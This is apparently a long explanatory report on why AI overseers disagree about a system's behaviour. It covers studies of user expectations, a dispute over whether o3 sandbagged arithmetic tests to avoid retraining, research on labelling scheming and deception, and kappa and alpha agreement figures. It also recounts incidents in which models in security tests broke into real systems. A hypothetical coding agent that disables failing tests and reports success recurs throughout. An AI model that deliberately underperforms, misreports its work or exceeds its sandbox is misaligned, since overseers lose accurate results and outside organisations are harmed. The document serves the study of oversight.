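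People seem to start exploring again when they know they have a new model. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 users in chat logs as they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. By their last sessions with the old model, most had settled into fixed ways of phrasing their requests. In their first sessions with the new one, their phrasing varied about as much as a typical beginner's. This is moderately reassuring, but those users chose to switch, and an overseer who doesn't know about an update has no reason to explore.

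Past versions also affect how people judge the current one. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) linked negative reviews of a chatbot app to the version each reviewer was using, and found that reviewers often complained by comparing it with an earlier one. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found that reactions to new models varied widely with the provider and the circumstances of the release. Complaints and forum posts are far from a random sample of opinion, but they make it plausible that an overseer who remembers the last version will judge the same output differently from one who has just joined.

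The evaluation lead will usually be the first to learn how a new version behaves, because testing it is the lead's job. The monitor has to learn from live runs, and may learn slowly. The workers in Bansal's study found out after every decision whether they had been right, but a monitor who overlooks a workaround gets no such correction.

### Different jobs and different expectations

For *How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team*, Piorkowski, Park and colleagues (2021) interviewed three data scientists and a strategy consultant at IBM who built AI systems for other departments. According to the consultant, one group of clients was used to software that follows fixed rules, and would insist that a single feature of a case should always produce a match. When further work on a model didn't improve it, the consultant struggled to convince clients that nothing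 was broken.

Explaining the measurements was hard too. The consultant spent two to three days on three slides about precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases it finds. The clients came to understand both terms better but still couldn't see what they meant for the business. One data scientist said that different clients judged improvement by different measures, so no single explanation worked for everyone.

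An evaluation lead who finds that a coding agent respects permissions in 99 percent of runs may consider that a good score, while a release manager responsible for 10,000 runs a month will think of 100 violations. They believe the same thing about the agent's behaviour, but if the test report is vague, the manager could assume a quite different number.

Some of the apparent difference between roles comes from samples and access. People at IBM joined and left projects at different stages, so they didn't see much of their colleagues' work. The developers were also often the only ones who could explain what a model was doing, which gave them great influence over what clients believed. That influence can make beliefs more similar without making them more accurate. The study shows that such gaps occur, but it is small and includes only the developers' accounts, so it can't show how large the gaps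 are.

Whatever their role, overseers have to guess how a system will behave in situations they haven't seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such guesses. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

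For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. When they did, the revisions followed a pattern that a small language model could learn from the responses. Given a random case in which people changed their minds and one in which they didn't, the model ranked the two correctly 81 percent of the time. It predicted a revision in 46 percent of cases after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. Two overseers who reason in the same way could therefore come to believe different things, because one who happens to see a failure is more likely to change their mind than one who sees a success.

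The predictable pattern also suggests that people share some habits of generalising, which can mislead a whole team at once. Respondents who saw Llama-2 70B correctly track the positions of players in a football match became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, which it got wrong. But Vafa and colleagues looked only at the overall pattern, and say that people may differ in how they generalise. It is not known how much of the disagreement among overseers comes from such differences.

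The models in that study are now old, but *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a similar habit. It cites experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that what is hard for humans is also hard for a language model. A release manager who has watched the coding agent fix a difficult bug might conclude that it can manage something as simple as asking before it uses a password, while an evaluation lead who has seen it fail at simple things would not.

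### Why o3 got answers wrong on purpose

In 2026, two groups of researchers disagreed about why OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes sandbagged. They had studied its behaviour in similar tests, and better samples and access wouldn't have prevented the dispute.

In the test, a model answers arithmetic questions. Its files include a document in which the developers warn that they won't deploy a model that scores above 50 percent, and will instead retrain it to remove its knowledge of arithmetic. A model that underperforms might be trying to avoid that outcome, or it might have concluded from an oddly worded task that the user wants it to do badly.

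Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda favoured the second explanation. They worked mainly on another model, DeepSeek's R1, and found that its written reasoning often showed confusion over whether the user wanted a high score or a low one. They then made two separate changes to remove the confusion without telling the model to do its best:

- They deleted the user's remark about wanting to see whether the model could be deployed, labelled the warning as a note for developers only, and made the document longer so that the warning looked less like an instruction.
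- They moved the warning into a log of past edits, with a note that the policy still applied but that models weren't supposed to see it.

Both changes largely eliminated underperformance in R1. The researchers then applied the same changes to o3 without adjusting them, and its underperformance disappeared. The threat of retraining was still there, so a model trying to avoid it should have kept getting answers wrong. The researchers concluded that confusion explained nearly all of the behaviour in both models.

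One of their results fits this account less well. When they only told R1 that the aim was to measure its maximum ability accurately, it still underperformed in 34.9 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent after the more thorough changes. In one run, R1 noted the clarification but decided to get half the answers wrong anyway so that it would be deployed. The researchers took this to mean that the clarification had not changed how R1 understood the task. It could also mean that R1 understood the task and preferred to be deployed.

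Bronson Schoen, who had worked on an earlier study of training models not to scheme, objected that confusion couldn't explain everything o3 did. His team had varied what would happen after a high score. o3 underperformed when the consequence was losing deployment or abilities, but not when it was something unrelated. A model that was merely unsure whether the user wanted a low score should have underperformed when the consequence was unrelated too. Schoen also pointed out that stopping the behaviour entirely took a great deal of explicit instruction, and that o3, when asked to grade its own transcripts, concluded that nobody would believe it had been confused.

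A co-author replied that clearer instructions would reduce underperformance on either explanation, and that o3's opinion of a transcript need not reflect what caused the behaviour. He also objected to the comparison of consequences. The prompt began by saying that the user wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, and only the warning about deployment conflicted with that wish, so it might be the only warning that caused confusion. He said he would consider it strong evidence of deployment-seeking if the same pattern appeared with the remark about deployment removed.

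Schoen's team already had such data, from 200 runs per condition. o3 still underperformed significantly under many versions of the prompt that lacked the remark when a high score threatened its deployment or abilities. It didn't do so under any version when the consequences were unrelated. The author accepted that this answered his objection.

The authors also called their sentence that confusion "fully explained" both models' behaviour poor writing, and offered to delete it. They had already said elsewhere in the original article that they were less sure about o3, because they couldn't read its full reasoning. They kept their conclusion about R1.

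Schoen claimed only that confusion did not explain all of o3's underperformance. The authors thought it was more useful to ask whether there was strong evidence that a wish to be deployed drove the behaviour, and the two sides still disagreed strongly about that. They also continued to disagree about what the changes to the test had shown. Schoen argued that one can nearly always find some change that makes misbehaviour disappear, so its disappearance proves little. The authors answered that they had designed their changes to affect only confusion, and had developed them on R1 before trying them on o3.

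Schoen has the better case on the narrow claim about o3, because a clear prediction of the confusion explanation failed in his data. Confusion may well still explain a large part of the behaviour, and the two groups' tests weren't identical.

If o3 was confused by the instructions, its developers can rewrite them and trust the next score. But if it lowered its scores to get deployed, they have reason to doubt its results on any test where a high score would count against it. People who held either explanation could have predicted the original test result equally well, so their mental models would have counted as shared until someone changed the prompt. The two sides made progress once one of them named a result that would change its mind.

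### How much intent to see in a transcript

The quarrel over o3 reflects a more general disagreement about how readily to attribute intentions to an AI system. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers who study AI scheming attribute intentions too readily. It compares their research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Enthusiasm for the ape research faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

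Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on scheming. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In another study, researchers counted a chess-playing model as cheating even if it had only made an unexpected move, which might have been a bad one. Many experiments also lack a harmless comparison. If a model wavers when given conflicting instructions about shutting itself down, Summerfield and colleagues would like to know whether it also wavers when given conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend.

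Summerfield and his colleagues want experimenters to use control conditions and to rule out simpler explanations first, though they don't conclude that AI systems can't scheme. Schoen's unrelated consequences were a control of this kind, and in that case the result counted against the simpler explanation. Schoen worries about the opposite mistake, arguing that people suggest a model was "just confused" so often that this could become a standing excuse for real misbehaviour. An overseer who shares Summerfield's concern and one who shares Schoen's will approach the same transcript with different assumptions.

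Overseers may still disagree after reading more closely. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that calling an output strategically deceptive requires judging what the model believes and what it is trying to do. (Nanda was also an author in the o3 dispute.) They compare a poker player's bluff with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens doors. To find out, an observer would have to see whether it behaves differently when its owner is plainly sceptical.

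Role-play makes labelling harder still. In one test of honesty, the model is told to play a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it wrote the scene as a novelist would, even describing its rigid posture. This counts as dishonest under the test's rules, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to make anyone believe anything.

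A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Someone who knows the model is Gemini might label its answers as lies, but they were honest if the prompt had in effect changed its belief about its identity. By contrast, when Gemini was playing characters from the honesty test, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always worked.

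Sometimes a model's written reasoning includes a plan to mislead someone, which leaves overseers little doubt about the model's intent. But Smith and colleagues warn that written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of the model's actual reasoning, and that more capable models may learn to leave such plans out.

Overseers of the coding agent will face the same problem if it disables a failing test and then reports that all tests passed. Suppose the shift monitor calls this deception, while the evaluation lead thinks the agent has picked up a habit of getting rid of failures and reporting success, with no aim of misleading anyone. The transcript fits both explanations. The dog example suggests that the company could run the task again and vary whether the agent has reason to think someone will check the disabled test. Hiding the change only when nobody seems likely to look would support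 the monitor's explanation, while behaving the same way every time would support the lead's.

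## How often people agree when they label the same AI behaviour

Suppose the shift monitor labels the agent's report on the disabled test "deceptive" and the evaluation lead labels it "not deceptive". Researchers run into the same problem when they ask people to label transcripts of AI behaviour, usually to check an automatic scorer. Many researchers have two or three people label some of the transcripts separately, then publish the inter-rater agreement, which is how often those people choose the same label. In recent studies, agreement ranges from little better than chance to nearly perfect.

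These studies directly measure how differently people can interpret the same record, although the participants were annotators rather than overseers and no live system depended on their answers.

### Cohen's kappa and rare behaviours

Say the monitor and the lead each read the same 100 transcripts and flag those in which the coding agent worked around a missing permission:

| | Lead flags | Lead clears | Total |
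|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Monitor clears | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two labellers agree on 90 percent of the transcripts, but they would agree on 82 percent by chance. Each flags only 10 percent, so if they flagged at random, both would flag 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1) and both would clear 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9).

Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

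kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The low figure here reflects a real problem, because the monitor and the lead each flag ten transcripts but have only five in common. Which runs the company investigates will therefore depend heavily on who reads them.

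If workarounds are common, both overseers might flag the same 45 transcripts, clear the same 45, and each flag 5 that the other clears. They still agree on 90 percent, but chance agreement is only 50 percent, so kappa is 0.80. Each now flags nine in ten of the transcripts the other flags. Raw agreement is most misleading when a behaviour is very rare. If a careful rater flags one transcript in 100, someone who clears all 100 without reading them will agree with that rater 99 percent of the time, but kappa will be zero.

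The same thing happens in real data. For *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that look up documents, pairs of trained annotators classified papers. On one question they agreed 89.8 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.87. On another they agreed more often, 92.4 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.64. Calculated from these figures, chance agreement was about 23 percent on the first question and 79 percent on the second.

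Some researchers think kappa scores are too low when a label is rare. *AVCORP* (2026), a study of how AI agents can recognise deception, therefore also reports a variant called PABAK, which ignores how rare the label is. For two labels, PABAK is twice the observed agreement minus one, so it would be 0.80 in both of the examples above. It is a poor guide for oversight because it can give the same score to overseers who confirm half of each other's flags and overseers who confirm nine in ten. The full table of counts is more useful than any single number, but few studies publish it.

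### What Krippendorff's alpha adds

Cohen's kappa works for two raters who have both labelled every item. In an oversight team, though, the release manager might read only 40 of the 100 transcripts, and the team might use a scale such as "harmless", "doubtful" and "serious" instead of a yes-or-no flag.

Krippendorff's alpha can handle both complications. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

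The expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from the pool of all raters' labels would differ. In the first example, the pool holds 20 flags and 180 clearances, so two random labels differ 18.1 percent of the time. The overseers actually disagreed 10 percent of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.10 / 0.181, or about 0.45.

For two raters with complete data, Krippendorff's alpha should be almost the same as kappa. In *RideWay* (2026), a test of AI agents that book rides, two annotators judged 23 pairs of items with a kappa of 0.658 and an alpha of 0.663. Alpha is more useful when there are three or more raters or some labels are missing. On an ordered scale, it can also count "harmless" against "serious" as a bigger disagreement than "harmless" against "doubtful". Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two raters, but it doesn't allow for missing labels or for the size of a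 disagreement.

### Results from recent studies

The lowest agreement figures come from *Inter-Agent Influence* by Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026). Their transcripts show one AI agent trying to influence another, for instance by persuading it to approve flawed code. They recruited 247 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to rate 300 transcripts. Of these, 53 received ratings from two different people.

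The raters first read the conversation and answered up to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the first agent had made a threat. Two raters of the same transcript gave the same answer 68 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.27. The raters then judged whether an automatic scorer had correctly labelled each statement it picked out. Here they agreed 76 percent of the time, but kappa fell to 0.14. Raters accepted about four in five of the scorer's labels, so two of them would often have agreed by chance.

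At the high end, *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.85 in a study of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the way its answers are scored. Two annotators labelled 120 items, each a set of instructions for a model, a passage of a model's reasoning, or a model's response. They agreed on 111 (93 percent).

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) had three annotators classify an AI agent's behaviour in a game. Four agents choose among four rooms. Three contain food, which is worth more to an agent that doesn't have to share it, and the fourth is a "death room", where an agent loses a point. Only one agent knows which room is the death room. The annotators assigned that agent's behaviour in each of 24 games to one of eight categories, such as openly naming the death room or luring another agent into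 it. Agreement (alpha) was 0.71 for the eight categories and 0.76 when the researchers grouped them into honest, deceptive and mixed.

Researchers commonly treat an alpha of at least 0.80 as good enough to rely on, and draw only tentative conclusions from one between 0.667 and 0.80. Casey and colleagues place their result in the tentative range and warn that it has a wide margin of error because it is based on 24 games.

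The agreement figure in *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't name the statistic. Ruan and colleagues study scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing misaligned goals. Two annotators independently labelled 50 records of AI agents at work, with "an agreement score of 0.78". This may well be a kappa, because the paper calls the agreement "substantial", a word researchers often use for kappas between 0.61 and 0.80.

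If 0.78 is raw agreement, the result is much weaker. About 83 percent of the labelled records counted as scheming, so two people labelling at random at that rate would agree 72 percent of the time. Raw agreement of 0.78 would then give a kappa of only about 0.22. The 83 percent figure comes from the scores of the researchers' automatic monitor, which had accuracy and precision of 83.03 percent and caught every case of scheming. This is possible only if it flagged every record. The monitor therefore matched the human labels 83 percent of the time, with a kappa of zero.

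Two other studies found intermediate levels of agreement. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents act when a task carries risks, three people from a pool of six labelled each agent thought or action. They were unanimous on 165 of 243 items, and alpha was 0.74. In *MemArena* (2026), a test of AI assistants that store personal information, Fleiss' kappa among three volunteers was 0.65 when they judged whether an answer was correct and 0.42 when they chose among five labels for how the assistant had handled permission to use information.

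| Study | What raters judged | Raters | Items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, Guo and colleagues | Four questions about a conversation | Two per transcript | 198 answers on 53 transcripts | Kappa 0.27 (68% raw) |
| Smith, Guo and colleagues | Whether a scorer's label was right | Two per transcript | 397 labels from the same transcripts | Kappa 0.14 (76% raw) |
| *MemArena* | Handling of permissions, five labels | Three | 198 | Fleiss' kappa 0.42 |
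| *MemArena* | Correct or incorrect answer | Three | 299 | Fleiss' kappa 0.65 |
| Casey and colleagues | Deception in a game, eight categories | Three | 24 | Alpha 0.71 |
| *AURA-Eval* | Agents' thoughts and actions | Three per item | 243 | Alpha 0.74 (77% raw) |
| Ruan and colleagues | Scheming | Two | 50 | 0.78, statistic not named |
| Biddulph and Carroll | Reward hacking | Two | 120 | Kappa 0.85 (93% raw) |

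### Do people agree more about acts than about intentions?

Raters will probably agree more often on what a system did than on what it was trying to do, because they can see a command in a log but have to infer its purpose. If so, overseers could avoid many disputes by writing rules about acts, such as "changed a folder's protection", and leaving out words like "deceptive".

Biddulph and Carroll's study provides the cleanest test, because the same two people labelled several kinds of item. For some items they judged a response, for instance whether it agreed with a user's delusional belief. For others they read instructions and judged whether these told a model to exploit the scoring. In the third kind they had to decide from a model's own reasoning whether it intended to do so. The researchers calculated kappa for groups of 15 items. It was 0.73 and 1.00 for responses, 1.00 and 0.87 for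 instructions, and only 0.44 and 0.33 for reasoning. (In two more groups the annotators gave every item the same label, which leaves kappa undefined.)

The kappas make the difference in agreement look larger than it was. The annotators disagreed on six of the 45 passages of reasoning and on three of the other 75 items. If the kind of item had no effect on agreement, a gap at least this large in the expected direction would still occur about 7 percent of the time.

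Biddulph and Carroll explain why reasoning was hard to label. In one case, a model wrote that the user thought the answer was A and that it needed to understand why, then eventually answered A. It never wrote that it chose A because of the user, so careful readers could disagree about whether it intended to match the user's answer or did so by coincidence.

Two AI models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5, also labelled a much larger sample. They disagreed on 18.0 percent of 500 passages of reasoning and on 4.2 percent of 500 sets of instructions. This gap is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the instructions came mostly from the task where they were easiest to judge. The models disagreed more about reasoning in two of the three tasks, but slightly more about instructions in the third, a word puzzle.

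The conversations between AI agents fit the idea less well:

| What raters judged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent made a threat | 77% | 0.39 |
| Whether it tried to persuade | 58% | 0.17 |
| Whether it offered to change its proposal | 72% | 0.09 |
| Whether it refused an instruction | 66% | 0.08 |
| Whether the scorer had correctly identified a false claim | 77% | 0.01 |

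The kappas show no clear general advantage for acts. Threats rank first and persuasion second, as expected, since threats are fairly concrete and persuasion is vaguer. But offering to change a proposal and refusing an instruction are also acts, and both have kappas close to zero. So do false claims, even though raters could check the source documents. Each row is based on 39 to 108 answers, giving a margin of error of roughly ±0.3 or more, so the exact order means little.

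Refusals were hard to label. Raters had to count a refusal if the agent declined an instruction from its own side, but not if it declined a request from the other agent, so someone who read "I will not revise it" had to work out who had asked for the revision. The automatic scorer got several such cases wrong.

*Four Bridges* went furthest in removing intentions from its rubric. Raters used only the agent's messages and moves, and ignored its written private thoughts. If the agent suggested the death room to another player and never hinted at the danger, they classified this as luring, whatever the agent's reasons. The resulting alpha of 0.71 was respectable but below 0.80. Most of the remaining disagreements between the annotators and the automatic classifier were about whether the informed agent or another player had first proposed the dangerous plan, and whether a later warning cancelled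 an earlier lure.

Comparisons between studies are also inconclusive. SchemeArena's raters had to judge whether an agent was concealing a misaligned goal, a judgement far removed from any observable act. If their agreement score of 0.78 is a kappa, they agreed more than the raters who labelled moves in a game.

On this evidence, people probably agree somewhat more often when they label acts, but only if the rubric settles the borderline cases. For example, "worked around a missing permission" describes an act, but if the agent copies a read-only file into another folder and edits the copy, the monitor may flag a workaround while the lead clears the run because the original file is untouched.

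### Differences in raters and items

The studies differ in much more than their rubrics. Smith, Guo and colleagues told their raters that they didn't need to be experts or follow the technical details, and gave them conversations about privacy law and code security that took 10 to 40 minutes to rate. Biddulph and Carroll's annotators worked from long definitions with many explicit exceptions. *AURA-Eval*'s labellers went over the rubric together first and could see its full definitions as they worked. Any of these differences might affect agreement more than whether the label was about an act or an intention.

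Training probably improves agreement, but none of these studies compared trained with untrained raters on the same items. All 32 annotators in *Protection Is Not One Event* scored at least 95 percent on a 100-item test before they began. Their agreement still varied between questions, with a kappa of 0.87 on one and 0.64 on another.

The choice of items can change kappa even when the raters are equally good. Suppose the monitor and the lead each catch 90 percent of real workarounds and wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless runs, and that their mistakes are independent:

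| Share of runs with a workaround | Raw agreement | Kappa | Share of one overseer's flags that the other confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.72 | 86% |
| 2% | 90% | 0.23 | 28% |

The overseers are the same in both rows. In the second row, most of their flags are false alarms, and they raise these false alarms on different runs from one another.

Researchers often choose items in which the behaviour they want to study is common. Biddulph and Carroll took half of each group from models that exploited the scoring at least 60 percent of the time. SchemeArena includes only scenarios in which at least one model schemed during a trial. *AURA-Eval* dropped eight of its 251 sampled items, possibly including some of the hardest, before calculating agreement. A company that reads about a kappa of 0.85 shouldn't expect its own overseers to agree as closely on an ordinary shift, when nearly every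 run is harmless.

### Experts rating what studies prove

Experts still have to use judgement. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of AI behaviour for evidence of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and self-replication. It defines loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system.

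Three of the researchers independently rated each study for each property it covered. They judged whether the test measured the property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They rated each point "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and settled disagreements by majority vote.

Under their rules, one rater's vote can change how a study is classified. A study judged "insufficient" on any one of the three points counts as "speculative" evidence, however well it did on the other two. If two raters think a test is just realistic enough to merit caution and the third thinks it is insufficient, the study counts as weak evidence. If one of the two switched to "insufficient", it would become speculative.

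The verdict on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, depended more than any other on how strictly the researchers scored the studies. Their main verdict was "weakly implausible" on current evidence, but more generous scoring could change this to "weakly plausible", and more conservative scoring to "highly implausible". Stricter scoring probably leads to a stronger conclusion because the best study found evidence against situational awareness, while two weaker studies found evidence for it. Strict scoring can disqualify the weaker studies, leaving only the evidence against.

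This shows how much a verdict can depend on where an expert sets the threshold, which Uuk and colleagues list as a limitation. It doesn't measure how often the three raters disagreed, because a two-to-one vote and a unanimous vote produce the same majority verdict. Their ratings may also be more alike than those of three people working independently, because the raters partly shared lists of each study's possible weaknesses that an AI model had written. If the evaluation lead and the release manager read the same AI-written summary before they judge a test result, their agreement will likewise be weaker evidence about the result.

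### The same written rules, applied differently

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, suggests that applying the same detailed rules isn't enough to make evaluators agree. Its evaluators were AI models, so it provides only indirect evidence about people.

Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. Claude flagged 48.1 percent of the responses as problematic, Gemini 36.5 percent and o3 35.5 percent, so Claude and o3 disagreed on at least 630 responses. Fleiss' kappa for the three was 0.42, which implies that pairs of models agreed on about 72 percent of responses on average.

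In one case, the evaluators disagreed over whether a response broke the rule on being factual by deliberately including only some of the relevant facts. In another, o3 flagged a response for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice, although the response was framed as educational. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the rules and few from oversight or error.

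The scenarios were deliberately hard, each forcing a choice between two values, and everyday responses would probably have caused fewer disputes. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), the study also found that wide differences in models' behaviour on these scenarios strongly predicted a problem in the specification, such as a contradiction or a gap. A company can use this disagreement to find which of its rules need work.

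### What low agreement can mean

Low agreement has at least three possible causes, which a kappa score doesn't distinguish. The raters may have been careless, the rubric may have been vague, or the raters may have had different mental models of the system.

Careless mistakes should fall on different questions for different raters. Smith, Guo and colleagues found that raters matched the automatic scorer on 75 percent of the first four questions but matched each other on only 68 percent. If the scorer were always right and each rater independently made mistakes on a quarter of the questions, raters would match the scorer 75 percent of the time and each other 62.5 percent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The observed figures are close to these, so hasty or tired reading could explain much of the disagreement. Researchers could test this by giving raters the same transcripts again a few weeks later.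 Someone who often contradicts their own earlier labels is probably guessing or not paying attention.

A vague rubric produces disagreements that cluster around particular rules. The same researchers read 48 cases in which raters had rejected the scorer's label and concluded that the scorer broke its own rules in 12. Almost all of the other 36 came from ambiguity in the rubric. For example, one question asked whether the agent had "at any point" offered to change its proposal. The scorer applied this literally, but human raters, working separately, stopped counting such offers once the other agent had rejected the proposal, presumably because they thought a later concession no longer concerned the proposal under review. More careful reading wouldn't have prevented this, so the team would have to revise the rubric or have someone adjudicate the disputed cases.

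Different mental models should also produce consistent disagreements, but these depend on what each person believes about the system. Suppose the monitor labels every case where the agent disables a test without reporting it as deception, and the lead labels none of them as deception. Each would probably give the same labels again next month, and each could defend them under a rubric that defines deception as "intending to mislead". If they disagree because they explain the agent's behaviour differently, their predictions about new situations should differ too.

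People can also agree on a label while disagreeing about the agent. If the company replaces "deception" with "disabled a test and didn't report it", the two will probably agree on nearly every transcript and their kappa will rise, although neither has changed their mind about the agent. The researchers who argued over o3 agreed that it had got answers wrong on purpose but disagreed about why. A high kappa shows that overseers apply a label in the same way, but they may still expect different behaviour from the next version.

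## How differing beliefs let failures through

When two people label the same transcript differently, their disagreement causes harm only if someone makes a decision that depends on the label. If the shift monitor and the evaluation lead expect different things of the coding agent, this can lead to a bad decision in several ways. They may not know that they disagree, or only one of them may have heard that the agent changed. They may also both know that they disagree, but the release manager sides with the one who is wrong.

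Each of these has also happened in real life. The cases below concern security tests that Anthropic ran in 2026, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, and a 2025 update to ChatGPT.

### Silence taken for agreement

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) explains how a disagreement can stay hidden between people who talk regularly. The paper uses "common ground" to mean the mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions of people who work together. People who have common ground can speak in shorthand, but the shorthand fails when they wrongly assume they have it.

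Their main example is a small office mishap. Gary had given a talk in Scotland, and his colleague Dave was to give the same one in Vienna. Gary asked his production associate, Veronica, to send Dave "the presentation", by which he meant everything he had used, including the handouts for an exercise. Veronica sent only the slides. Dave confirmed that they had arrived, then struggled to put together the missing material himself. Gary found out the day before Dave left, and only because he dropped in and noticed that Dave seemed under pressure.

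Klein and colleagues break this kind of failure into four steps:

1. One person believes that a colleague knows something.
2. The colleague doesn't know it, and doesn't know that he is supposed to.
3. The colleague therefore doesn't ask about it.
4. The first person takes the lack of a question as confirmation that the colleague knows.

The first person has a false second-order belief, which grows stronger each day that nobody asks. It also distorts how they interpret what they hear later. Gary would have interpreted anything Dave told him about his preparations on the assumption that Dave had the handouts. People in this position tend to explain away small oddities, sometimes with elaborate stories, until something happens that they can't explain.

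A message succeeds only if the recipient notices it, reads it, understands it and acts on it. Inferring an earlier stage from a later one is fairly safe, since someone who has acted on a message has almost certainly read it, but inferring a later stage from an earlier one is risky. Gary knew that Veronica had sent something and that Dave had received it, and concluded that both had understood what he wanted.

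Asking a question doesn't always help, either. In a flight simulation that Klein and colleagues describe, the crew saw signs of a fuel leak but suspected a faulty gauge. A real leak would have made one wing lighter and the plane harder to handle, so the captain asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. He said no. The plane was handling badly, but he was managing to keep it level, and he assumed the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel. The captain would have learned more by asking whether the plane felt unbalanced.

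### A test environment that was online

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a misunderstanding with much worse consequences. Anthropic develops the Claude models and hires outside firms to build some of its security tests. In these tests, a model must find information hidden on a fictional company's network. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But one of the outside firms, Irregular, had built environments in which the machines were connected to the internet.

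Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs. In six of them, a model had gone beyond the exercise and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The systems belonged to three organisations, and neither of the two that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything. Anthropic hadn't noticed either, although the earliest of these runs dated from April. It began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

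Anthropic evidently believed the environments were sealed, since it said so in its prompts. What Irregular believed is less clear. Anthropic blamed "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", which suggests the two firms believed different things. But it also wrote that neither firm had known about the misconfiguration until July, which suggests they shared the same mistaken belief.

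Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* leaves the matter open. The firm wrote that internet access had been "unintentionally made available" and explained that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. It now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers to prevent further misunderstandings.

Two versions of events are plausible. In one, people at Irregular treated an online environment as a normal option, while Anthropic took a sealed one for granted. Each assumed the other had the same picture and nobody asked, just as in the Vienna story. In the other version, everyone thought the environment was sealed. The overseers' mental models would then have been similar but inaccurate, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. Both versions could be partly true. For example, an engineer at Irregular might have known that some environments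 were online without knowing what Anthropic's prompts told the models.

Evidence of who saw what is missing. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked whether anyone at either firm had noticed unexpected network traffic before 23 July, and whether anyone was responsible for reviewing the logs. He complained that Anthropic's earlier reply had not addressed this. If someone saw the traffic and thought it was normal, the first version is right.

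On either version, a simple attempt to open a public website from the test machine before the first run would have exposed the problem. Anthropic named careful validation of this kind as one of several measures that could have prevented the incidents. Reading transcripts would have been a much less reliable way to find the incidents. Someone who read 500 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 2 percent chance of including any of the six in which a model attacked a real system, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95 percent chance. Other runs may have contained harmless signs of an open connection, but these would have helped only a reader who was looking for them.

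Anthropic didn't have strong protection of either kind. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the disclosure, it acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had mostly just run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now wants its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Prompts used to state that the model had no internet access, and Anthropic now wants them to include an instruction not to use the internet, which still applies if the overseers are wrong about the environment.

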